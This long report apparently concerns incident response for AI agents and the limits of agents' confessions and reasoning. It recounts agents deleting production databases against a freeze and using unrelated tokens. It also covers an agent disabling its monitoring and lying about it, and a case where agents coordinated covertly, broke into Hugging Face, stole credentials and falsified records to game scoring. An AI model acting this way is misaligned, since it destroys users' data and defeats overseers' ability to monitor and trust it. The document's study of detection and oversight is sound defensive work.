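- At first it reported that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in, according to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025).
- Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze, and it said yes, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes.
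- It named the command it had run, `npm run db:push`, and put the loss at 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025).
- It said that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database, and that it had destroyed every earlier version.

The last claim was false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit had stated in its quick-start guide that a rollback covered database changes.

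Replit made the agent and hosted the database, so there is no separate account from a hosting provider. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said that Replit had backups. He also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. This suggests that the agent's claim was a plausible guess about a feature it had no information on, although Lemkin called it a lie. Lemkin later told Fortune, in *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

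Reports differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both may be describing Lemkin's use of Replit's rollback. The agent's false claim also spread. Five days after Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features.

The order of events is also unclear. According to Fortune, the agent said it panicked when its queries returned nothing. If that happened before it ran the command, either the queries were faulty or something had already emptied the database. Operators could establish the order from the database's log, but not by asking the agent again.

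### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted the company's live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

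1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway one deletion request. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

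Crane published this account about 30 hours later, while the data still seemed lost. Railway gave its version after recovering the data, in a post by its employee Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two agree on the request but differ on what surrounded it:

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Nothing warned PocketOS that it could delete data, and every Railway token has full access | It had access to the whole account; narrower tokens existed, but the setup page did not make the choice obvious |
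| Deletion | Railway asked for no confirmation | An old route into its system deleted volumes at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they were gone too | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept copies elsewhere |
| Recovery | Railway could not say whether it was possible | Railway recovered all the data |

Crane had good reasons to think the backups were gone. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and its interface no longer offered them. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. His belief that the backups were lost was mistaken, and it came from Railway's display rather than from a claim by the agent. As at Three Mile Island, the display did not show the system's physical state. Only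 someone who could inspect Railway's storage could correct his mistake.

Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reported no reply from either. Railway therefore confirmed what the agent did, but the explanation of why it did so came from Crane and the agent.

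### What the confessions were worth

Both confessions correctly identified the destructive action, so an operator who reads that the agent ran `npm run db:push`, or sent a deletion request to Railway, can go straight to the right log.

The explanations around that fact are much weaker. The Replit agent's admission repeated Lemkin's question almost word for word, saying it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". It also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin asked for a score, rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. Neither statement corresponds to anything a log could confirm. It said it had destroyed months of work, although the project was nine days old. (The contacts may have taken longer to collect.)

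The PocketOS agent's confession looks more precise. It said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked whether another environment used the same volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. An operator could check the last two statements against a trace, which would show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened the documentation. But a trace would show the guess only if the agent had written it down before acting.

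The confession, as Crane quotes it, never mentions the token. The token was one of the most urgent things to know about during the incident, because it still gave access to the whole account and someone needed to revoke it. A reader could agree with every line of the confession and still leave the token active. Omissions were also the errors people missed most often in Park and colleagues' experiment.

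The agents' confessions also shaped other people's accounts. Crane wrote that the agent had tried to "fix" the credential mismatch, which was the agent's own word. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. SaaStr described the Replit agent as having "panicked", again the agent's word. A responder who found the same motive in three reports might think that three sources agreed, when all three could derive from one answer. The Lion Air crew had a similar problem when air traffic control read back an altitude that came from their own aircraft.

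### Why the model has no stored motive to report

Suppose the operator of the invoice agent asks why it refunded 2,100 invoices. The agent's software sends the model the record so far, which includes the task, the memory note, the billing export and the refund call, followed by the operator's question. The model then generates a likely continuation of that text. Unless the software kept the chain of thought, there is no saved reason for the model to look up. A different model that the company had never used could generate a similar answer from the same record.

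The original model may have an advantage over that stranger because it repeats much of its earlier internal computation when it processes the same text again. Whatever drove the decision may therefore also influence the explanation. But the explanation still may not describe that computation accurately, and an operator has no simple way to tell whether it does.

A model can even explain events that never took place. In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the AI Weirdness blogger asked ChatGPT about advice it had supposedly given a month earlier to hire a giraffe as a company's chief executive. No such conversation existed, but ChatGPT still apologized. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that such text has the form of an apology because chatbots echo what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt chatbots can apologize at all.

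An agent's explanation can wrongly deny fault as well as wrongly admit it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI discovered in October 2026, in which an agent removed a monitoring tool and then falsely told its user that it had not. Operators therefore have no more reason to trust an agent's confession than its denial.

Pressing for a fuller confession is unlikely to help. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke uses the Replit conversation to argue against forcing a model to admit a mistake. A practical reason to avoid this during an incident is that each angry question and apology stays in the context window, so if the agent resumes work, it works from a longer and more emotional record. "List the commands you ran after 1:40, with their results" is a better request than "Why did you betray my instructions?" because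 the operator can check the answer against the trace.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

A chain of thought has a clear advantage over a confession because the model writes it before acting. It can't be an excuse for a deletion that hasn't happened yet, and it can affect what the model does, because the model reads its own reasoning as it continues. How useful it is depends on how often it includes what actually changed the model's behavior. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer.

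Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A, or hidden data containing the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

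Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the prompt presented the answer as the product of unauthorized access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek 19%. In most cases where a hint changed the answer, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned about the hint.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier experiments, from 2023, in which Lanham and colleagues cut models' chains of thought short or inserted errors into them. The models could still reach the right answer. When a model does, its answer probably didn't depend entirely on the written reasoning.

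Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but justifies it with different arguments. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

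The chain of thought can still be useful despite these results. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argue in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model can follow a hint without writing about it when the hint simply names the answer, because no reasoning is needed. When they used hints that a model had to reason through to benefit from, the chains of thought nearly always showed that the model had used them.

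In the PocketOS case, searching files for a token and composing a deletion request took several steps, so a chain of thought would probably mention the search. Assuming that a staging volume was separate from the live one took a single step, and the agent could have acted on that assumption without writing it down.

### The evidence from 2026

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews more recent findings that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one comparison, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the test used only hints that expressed someone's opinion.

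The same review describes another reason to be cautious about relying on an agent's reasoning to find a bad input. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, they may comment on information that looks suspicious but use information that looks useful without mentioning it. The memory note "duplicate invoices mean double charges" would have looked useful to the invoice agent. However, the study covered only puzzles and one model, which is now fairly old.

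*Lie to Me* also describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can follow a model's behavior from its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors, and monitorability varies sharply between model families. A company that replaces the model inside its agent should therefore test again whether the reasoning reveals known faults, because the new model's reasoning may be less informative.

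*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another gap, between open-weight models' reasoning and their final answers. If the two can differ, a status line taken from the agent's final message may omit something in its reasoning. It would be better for the display to link to the original reasoning than to rely on the agent's summary.

Reading chains of thought during an incident is most useful when they contain something specific. From a line such as "the domain token might work for this", the operator can learn of a credential that did not appear in any alert, and someone can check it within a minute. Proving that the agent used the token would take other evidence, such as the hosting provider's log. OpenAI also uses chains of thought as a basis for alerts.

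An agent may act on a memory note, a hint in a web page or a plan to delete something without mentioning it in its reasoning, so an operator should never rule out a suspected cause because it is missing from the chain of thought. The reasoning may also accurately record a confident but false belief. In the invoice case, even a fully accurate record of the agent's reasoning would include the false claim that customers had paid twice.

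### What to ask the agent and what to measure

An operator can use the agent's account, whether written before or after the action, to decide where to look first. The operator needs a measurement from outside the agent before deciding to stop looking, leave the agent running or give up on a recovery.

| Question | How the agent's account can help | What should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What did it change? | It can name the command and the target | The log of the database or hosting provider |
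| Is it still acting? | It can list jobs that it started | Running processes, queues and new requests |
| What else can it reach? | It may mention a token or an account | The provider's list of active tokens and their permissions |
| Did it respect a freeze? | It can quote the instruction | A record of changes made since the freeze began |
| Can anyone undo the damage? | It can suggest recovery methods to try | A test restore, or someone with access to the storage |
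| What led it to act? | Its earlier reasoning can suggest a cause | The exact model input, then a replay with the suspected cause changed |

An early answer can do the most damage when the question is whether data can be recovered. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have abandoned data that a rollback could restore. When an agent reports that recovery is impossible, the operator should stop further writes, contact the hosting provider and try to restore a separate copy.

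Before rolling back the original, the operator should also save the transcript elsewhere. According to the Replit guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards later changes to the AI conversation as well as the database, so restoring the data could erase part of the record of how the agent deleted it.

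## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what responders and investigators could read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had investigated strange behavior by agents twice in the two weeks before the break-in, but they did not connect the break-in to their agents until a week after it ended. OpenAI had to explain what more than a thousand agents had done together over several days, from records far too long for anyone to read in full, whereas people at Replit and PocketOS had to explain one command run by one agent.

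The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they all installed software packages from the same internal service, Artifactory. In May, agents in training had discovered that they could leave notes for one another there. The first request OpenAI has identified in these notes was for a file missing from an agent's task. Other agents found the notes and replied, and they began using the service as a message board. Agents also found ways to reach the internet through Artifactory.

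### Alerts and decisions, June 27 to July 20

OpenAI published its account of the response on August 26. In outline:

| Date | What responders could see | What they concluded | What they were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert about scanning of the internal network, and a message board in Artifactory | The test did not have to stop | Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before |
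| July 5 | A failed Artifactory containing an unauthorized user and unauthorized add-ons | Agents had taken control of Artifactory, so staff rebuilt it | Leaders were unaware of the message board and of what the messages meant |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI's own data might be affected | Any sign that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | An ExploitGym run was responsible, so staff stopped the runs | The connection with Hugging Face |
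| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Both companies were probably investigating the same incident | A complete list of the model versions still running |

On June 27, responders correctly traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. One plausible reason is that the alert seemed to have an innocent explanation, because agents in a hacking test are told to attack software.

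Responders now knew the source of the activity, but not how far it had gone. On the evening of June 26, agents had created two administrator accounts in Artifactory. A list of its administrators would have included these two accounts, which nobody at OpenAI had added, yet responders apparently found no unauthorized account until July 5. Even earlier, in late May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and noticed agents going online without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

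By July 5, the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. Responders treated the problem as a software break-in, and by that standard they did careful work. They took the service offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness and reported it to the developer. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC), and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

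The repair closed one route but didn't change what the agents had learned to do. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later attack while the first message board was in use. The company later found that serious cases of unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. Nobody could have learned this by inspecting Artifactory. The people who knew about the message board on June 27 hadn't made its importance clear to the leaders handling the events of July 5. The Lion Air captain similarly left facts out of his report that would have helped the next crew.

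OpenAI reports no alert to its staff between July 8 and July 13, when the agents planned and carried out the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasizes that the company learned of it only a week later. Agents had left evidence in their chains of thought, where they wrote openly about the message board, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of that text on agents doing its internal coding work rather than on research tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

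At 12:03 on July 19, a security tool raised the alert that finally led to the cause. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of a machine running Artifactory, and created another administrator account. OpenAI's timeline also records a cleanup at 17:11 that removed some of what the agents had created, but not whether agents or staff did it.

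The connection with Hugging Face came from comparing the two companies' records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that they had already been revoked because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the outside storage account that the agents used. These matches were strong evidence that did not depend on any agent's explanation.

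Stopping everything took longer. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all jobs that used this family of research models. They then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. An operator who relied on the July 23 report would have been wrong for six days, so a report that everything has stopped needs to be checked, for example by searching for running copies.

### The 30-minute rule

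OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitoring programs that examine agents' chains of thought, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of cheating, sabotage and other misbehavior. It has also set time limits for the people who receive the alerts:

1. After a monitor flags worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment.
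3. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

The most important change is that the new rule treats uncertainty as a reason to pause a run. On June 27, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule suits agents well because a responder may be unable to explain an agent's behavior in half an hour but can still stop the agent, as the Denpasar crew stopped the trim motor.

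However, a lot depends on what counts as a false alert. The June 27 alert was correct, because agents were scanning the network. But a responder who closes every alert with an innocent-looking explanation could have dismissed it well within 30 minutes and let the test continue. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviors require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents. That definition would probably have mattered more on June 27 than the time limit.

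The time limit could have made a large difference on July 19. If notifying staff and checking the alert had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before OpenAI's timeline records the theft of the stored passwords and keys. This assumes that the rule covers alerts from security tools, although OpenAI describes it for the programs that monitor chains of thought.

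A large group of agents can still do a lot in half an hour. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed 7,677 actions by the agents on July 11, the busiest day, an average of about 160 every half hour. The pause also has to reach every agent involved, and OpenAI is still developing tools that would let responders halt all tests of a given type at once.

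OpenAI can pause its tests often because no customers are waiting on them. A company whose agent processes payments would first have to work out what a safe pause is. For the invoice agent, it might mean holding queued refunds and leaving completed ones alone.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the agents in time?

OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The dates make this plausible. Agents wrote the first message on the new board at 16:01 on July 8, about two and a half days before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. A monitor that missed the first day of messages could still have paged the team more than a day before that leak.

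The agents also made little effort to hide their actions from anyone reading their reasoning. When one found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Coordinating with strangers through an unfamiliar channel also takes several steps of reasoning, so by METR's earlier argument, the chain of thought was likely to show the coordination.

But OpenAI improved its monitors using knowledge of this incident, and it acknowledges in its report that hindsight helped it find more of the kinds of behavior that occurred. Testing the improved monitors on the same incident therefore doesn't show how well they would detect a new one. A fairer test would use incidents that the developers had never examined, mixed with a realistic amount of normal work. OpenAI gives no figure for how many false alerts the monitors would have raised in July, so it is hard to know how closely staff would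 have looked at a real one.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, disagreed about how clearly an alert would have shown the problem. One worried about an employee who receives alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents, each condensed through several layers of AI-written summaries. Because agents often wander into unrelated topics, the commenter argued, an alert that one was trying to open a Hugging Face account might seem unremarkable. Another replied that a good alert would also show that the agent was cheating, coordinating on a board that should not exist, and attacking another company. The first commenter agreed that monitoring would probably have caught this incident early, but expected later ones to be harder to catch if agents wrote less openly and divided the incriminating steps among themselves.

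Some evidence supports that concern. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehavior than those of earlier models, so OpenAI's claim about July may not hold for newer models. The monitoring also adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

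Responders received an alert and saw the message board on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and decided that the run could continue. Even a perfect monitor could only have paged them, and an earlier page in July would have helped only if they had then made a different decision. OpenAI's claim is therefore about detection, while prevention would have depended on the new rule.

### What METR and Redwood received

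OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Some files had been split into so many pieces that the board's records came to 1.2 million entries. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

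The first message on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent that posted it had named itself after its task and was asking for ideas, because the flaw it had been told to exploit affected data that the program never used. METR found such messages hard to interpret without the surrounding transcript, although other agents often seemed to understand them immediately.

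The investigators did not get all the transcripts at once, and their understanding changed as they received more:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The set contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The set covered a little over 90% of activity on the main board |

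OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for known signs of the break-in, which mostly turned up agents doing things it already knew about. The final set came from a simpler search for every ExploitGym agent whose transcript referred to the message board during the week of the attack.

METR discovered the gap by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. In the second visit, 15 of the 100 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR found the author of only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. With the final set, METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them and six more to a likely source.

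Operators could use the same test on a much smaller system by picking 20 refunds at random from the payment service and looking for each in the invoice agent's trace. If several are missing, the trace is incomplete, and an action's absence from it is only weak evidence that the agent didn't take it.

### Missing times and unexplained endings

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing capacity. Without them, a reader could follow one agent's steps in order but could not tell which of two agents had acted first.

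METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent learned the time, for example by checking the date on its computer. It assumed that every step between two such moments took equally long. To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the known times around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

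Estimates for the transcripts as a whole are probably less accurate than these figures suggest, because the test covered places where known times were close together. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board. METR suspects that either the date was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or no tampering had taken place. Recording the time of each action would have taken almost no effort and avoided most of this work.

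The investigators also could not explain why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped together at about 01:30 on July 12. The loss of these agents was one of the main reasons the attack slowed down. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but does not know which one, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for it. A record of why each run ended (finished, out of budget, stopped by a person or crashed) would have settled the question.

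### A thousand pages of AI-written analysis

Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The work used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

METR had the model search every transcript separately for each of twelve kinds of behavior, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to alert a human. It listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample, and wrote up the results.

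The agents' summaries greatly reduced the reading but still ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators did not have time to read much of what the agents wrote about several topics, including how the attacking agents organized themselves into teams. METR also found the summaries hard to understand, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings.

Some of the analysis agents' work was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors remain, because it could check only a small part of the work by hand.

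The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look like routine testing. The AI-written summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

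This omission is more serious than a missing number because it changes what a reader thinks the agent was doing. Checking a sample of summaries against the original passages would reveal some of these errors, though METR found even this difficult because the transcripts were hard to interpret.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the incident. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it and the rest ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The investigators saw no specific sign that their analysis agents lied, but they acknowledge that they might not have detected it. A second analysis by another company's model would have been useful, because that model might have made different mistakes and the investigators could have checked the points where the two disagreed.

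METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both statements seem right, and they suggest that confidence in each finding should depend on how it can be checked. The number of agents on the message board is fairly reliable because METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. The finding that almost no agents considered alerting a human is weaker because it depends on the model having found every case.

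The model missed the falsified records in the transcripts during METR's first search for deception, and it missed several known cases in a later search specifically for tampering.

### When the record itself is false

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had deliberately falsified. METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification, and as far as it could tell, these were meant to fool the automated scoring of the agents' work, not human readers. But more skillful falsification would be harder to find, so the investigators could not rule it out.

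OpenAI seems to contradict this finding in its report, which says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those graders and monitors use a different copy of the records from the one METR received. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their task. It remains unclear whether the copies differ, which matters to anyone deciding which one to trust.

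In this incident, some agents wrote candidly about the falsification in their chains of thought while the corresponding tool records were wrong, even though an operator would normally trust a tool record more than an agent's explanation. An accurate source label would therefore have to show who could alter a record as well as which program wrote it, because a record is not an independent measurement if the agent can interfere with the software that records its tool calls.

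The monitoring system can also become a target. The passwords and keys that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. METR argues in an October 2026 post, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as other critical security systems. For an on-call operator, the practical safeguard is at least one record that the agent has no permission to change, such as the payment service's own log.

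### What Hugging Face could see from the other side

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' transcripts during the attack, but it had evidence from its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, already attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had detected and analyzed the break-in largely with its own AI. So both investigations relied on AI, but the AI analyzed different material in each.

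By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a timeline of the incident. According to noze, it covered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13, grouped into 6,280 clusters, with a count for each day. Forlini found it noticeably more technical than OpenAI's report. The timeline included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI published mostly text and a table of events. Readers can check this evidence without having to trust an agent's or a summarizer's account.

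System evidence is less useful for explaining motives. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test. METR concluded from the transcripts and messages that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. To Hugging Face, either motive could look like agents searching for private test data.

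The difference affects what might prevent a repeat. Hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking. They believed that a second check of their transcripts would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Investigators could learn of this mistaken belief only from the agents' own records.

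Hugging Face could cut off the agents on July 13 without knowing any of this, because evidence of what they were doing to its servers was enough to decide whether to act. The transcripts became more valuable afterwards, when researchers wanted to know why hundreds of agents had joined in.

### Objections to the investigation's scope

OpenAI set the limits of the METR and Redwood investigation. It covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all the material came from July 7 or later. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. Critics in the LessWrong discussion raised several objections:

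- The dates left out most of the earlier activity since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.
- The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what else the agents might have been willing to do.
- The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not test whether changing its instructions would change its behavior.
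- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and future access depended on its goodwill.

One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that agents had been coordinating before the main period began. The investigators had seen only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on July 6. A reply pointed out that the agreed scope excluded root causes, as the report made clear.

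That reply is accurate, but it is a better defense of the investigators than of the scope. METR offers a fuller defense in its report. OpenAI invited the team back twice, eventually supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use the research model. The investigators took no payment apart from the free credits and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced their judgment, but they stood by their findings.

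Withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The investigators corrected the common belief that the agents were stealing answers and were unusually open about the weaknesses of their evidence. But calling the investigation independent makes it sound broader than it was. Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, which outsiders would need to repeat the test.

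The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation, which is the biggest gap for anyone studying incident response. No outside party has checked why staff let the run continue on June 27, what leaders knew on July 5, or whether the new monitors would have paged anyone in time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. To learn why the early warnings failed, these researchers would also need the alerts as responders saw them and the messages in which staff decided what to do.

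## A worked design: what an operator should see in the first 30 minutes

An operator who reads 240 words a minute and does nothing else for 30 minutes will get through 7,200 words. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of 2 million tokens is about 1.5 million words, so the operator could read less than 0.5% of it in that time. Someone therefore has to decide before the incident which parts to show.

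### Starting from the operator's decisions

A designer can use goal-directed task analysis to decide what to display based on the operator's goals, rather than on what the software already records. As Endsley explains in *Determining SA Requirements*, the designer lists those goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision needs.

*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) identifies the information pilots need to dock ships on the St. Lawrence River in Canada. The researchers showed each of eight pilots a video of a difficult docking and sorted the information the pilots needed into Endsley's three levels. To turn into the basin, for example, a pilot has to perceive the wind, the current and the ship's speed, understand how far these will push the ship off course, and predict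 its position during the turn. The full analysis produced 80 items of perception, 26 of comprehension and 10 of projection.

No screen could usefully show 116 items at once, so the designer still has to choose among them. For an incident, it makes sense to show first what the earliest decisions need:

| Decision | Information it needs | Where to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Does something have to stop now? | What the agent is doing and has changed, compared with a normal day | First screen |
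| What should stop, and what breaks if it does? | Queued work, related agents, stop controls | First screen |
| Is the agent's account true? | Records that the agent cannot alter | First screen for contradictions, evidence layer for details |
| What caused this? | The model's inputs, memory entries and earlier steps | Evidence layer |
| Can the agent resume? | The cause, and whether it is still present | Evidence layer |

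This list draws on the accidents and agent incidents from Three Mile Island to Hugging Face, not on interviews with on-call staff, so a company should check it with the people who will be on call.

Operators also need to know what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people supervised an AI that graded answers. Participants asked for an interface that stated their responsibilities clearly, and one admitted slipping back into "old habits of grading exams". An on-call engineer could similarly fall back on debugging code while the refunds continue. The screen should show which actions the operator may take without asking anyone.

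### The first screen

Here is the screen for the invoice agent at 2:00, when the alert pages the operator:

| Field | What the screen shows | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| Task and authority | "Reconcile the March invoices and correct billing errors." Nightly job started it. May refund up to $500 without approval. | Measured: scheduler and permission settings, 02:00 |
| Current action | "Correcting approved duplicates" | Agent's report, 01:50 |
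| | 30 refunds a minute; 1,800 waiting | Measured: payment service, 02:00 |
| | Queue empty at 03:00, then emails to customers | Inferred from the rate and the agent's plan, 02:00 |
| Changes made outside | 300 refunds worth $39,000; 120 have reached banks; no emails | Measured: payment service and mail server, 02:00 |
| Unusual events | A normal day has 4 refunds | Measured: payment service, past 90 days |
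| | No March customer paid twice; no approval on record | Measured: payment service and approval system, 02:00 |
| Related agents | Reporting agent read the same billing export at 01:52 | Agents' trace, 02:00 |
| How to stop | Hold refunds: reversible, needs no approval. Pause agent: does not stop refunds. | Staff test, April 2 |

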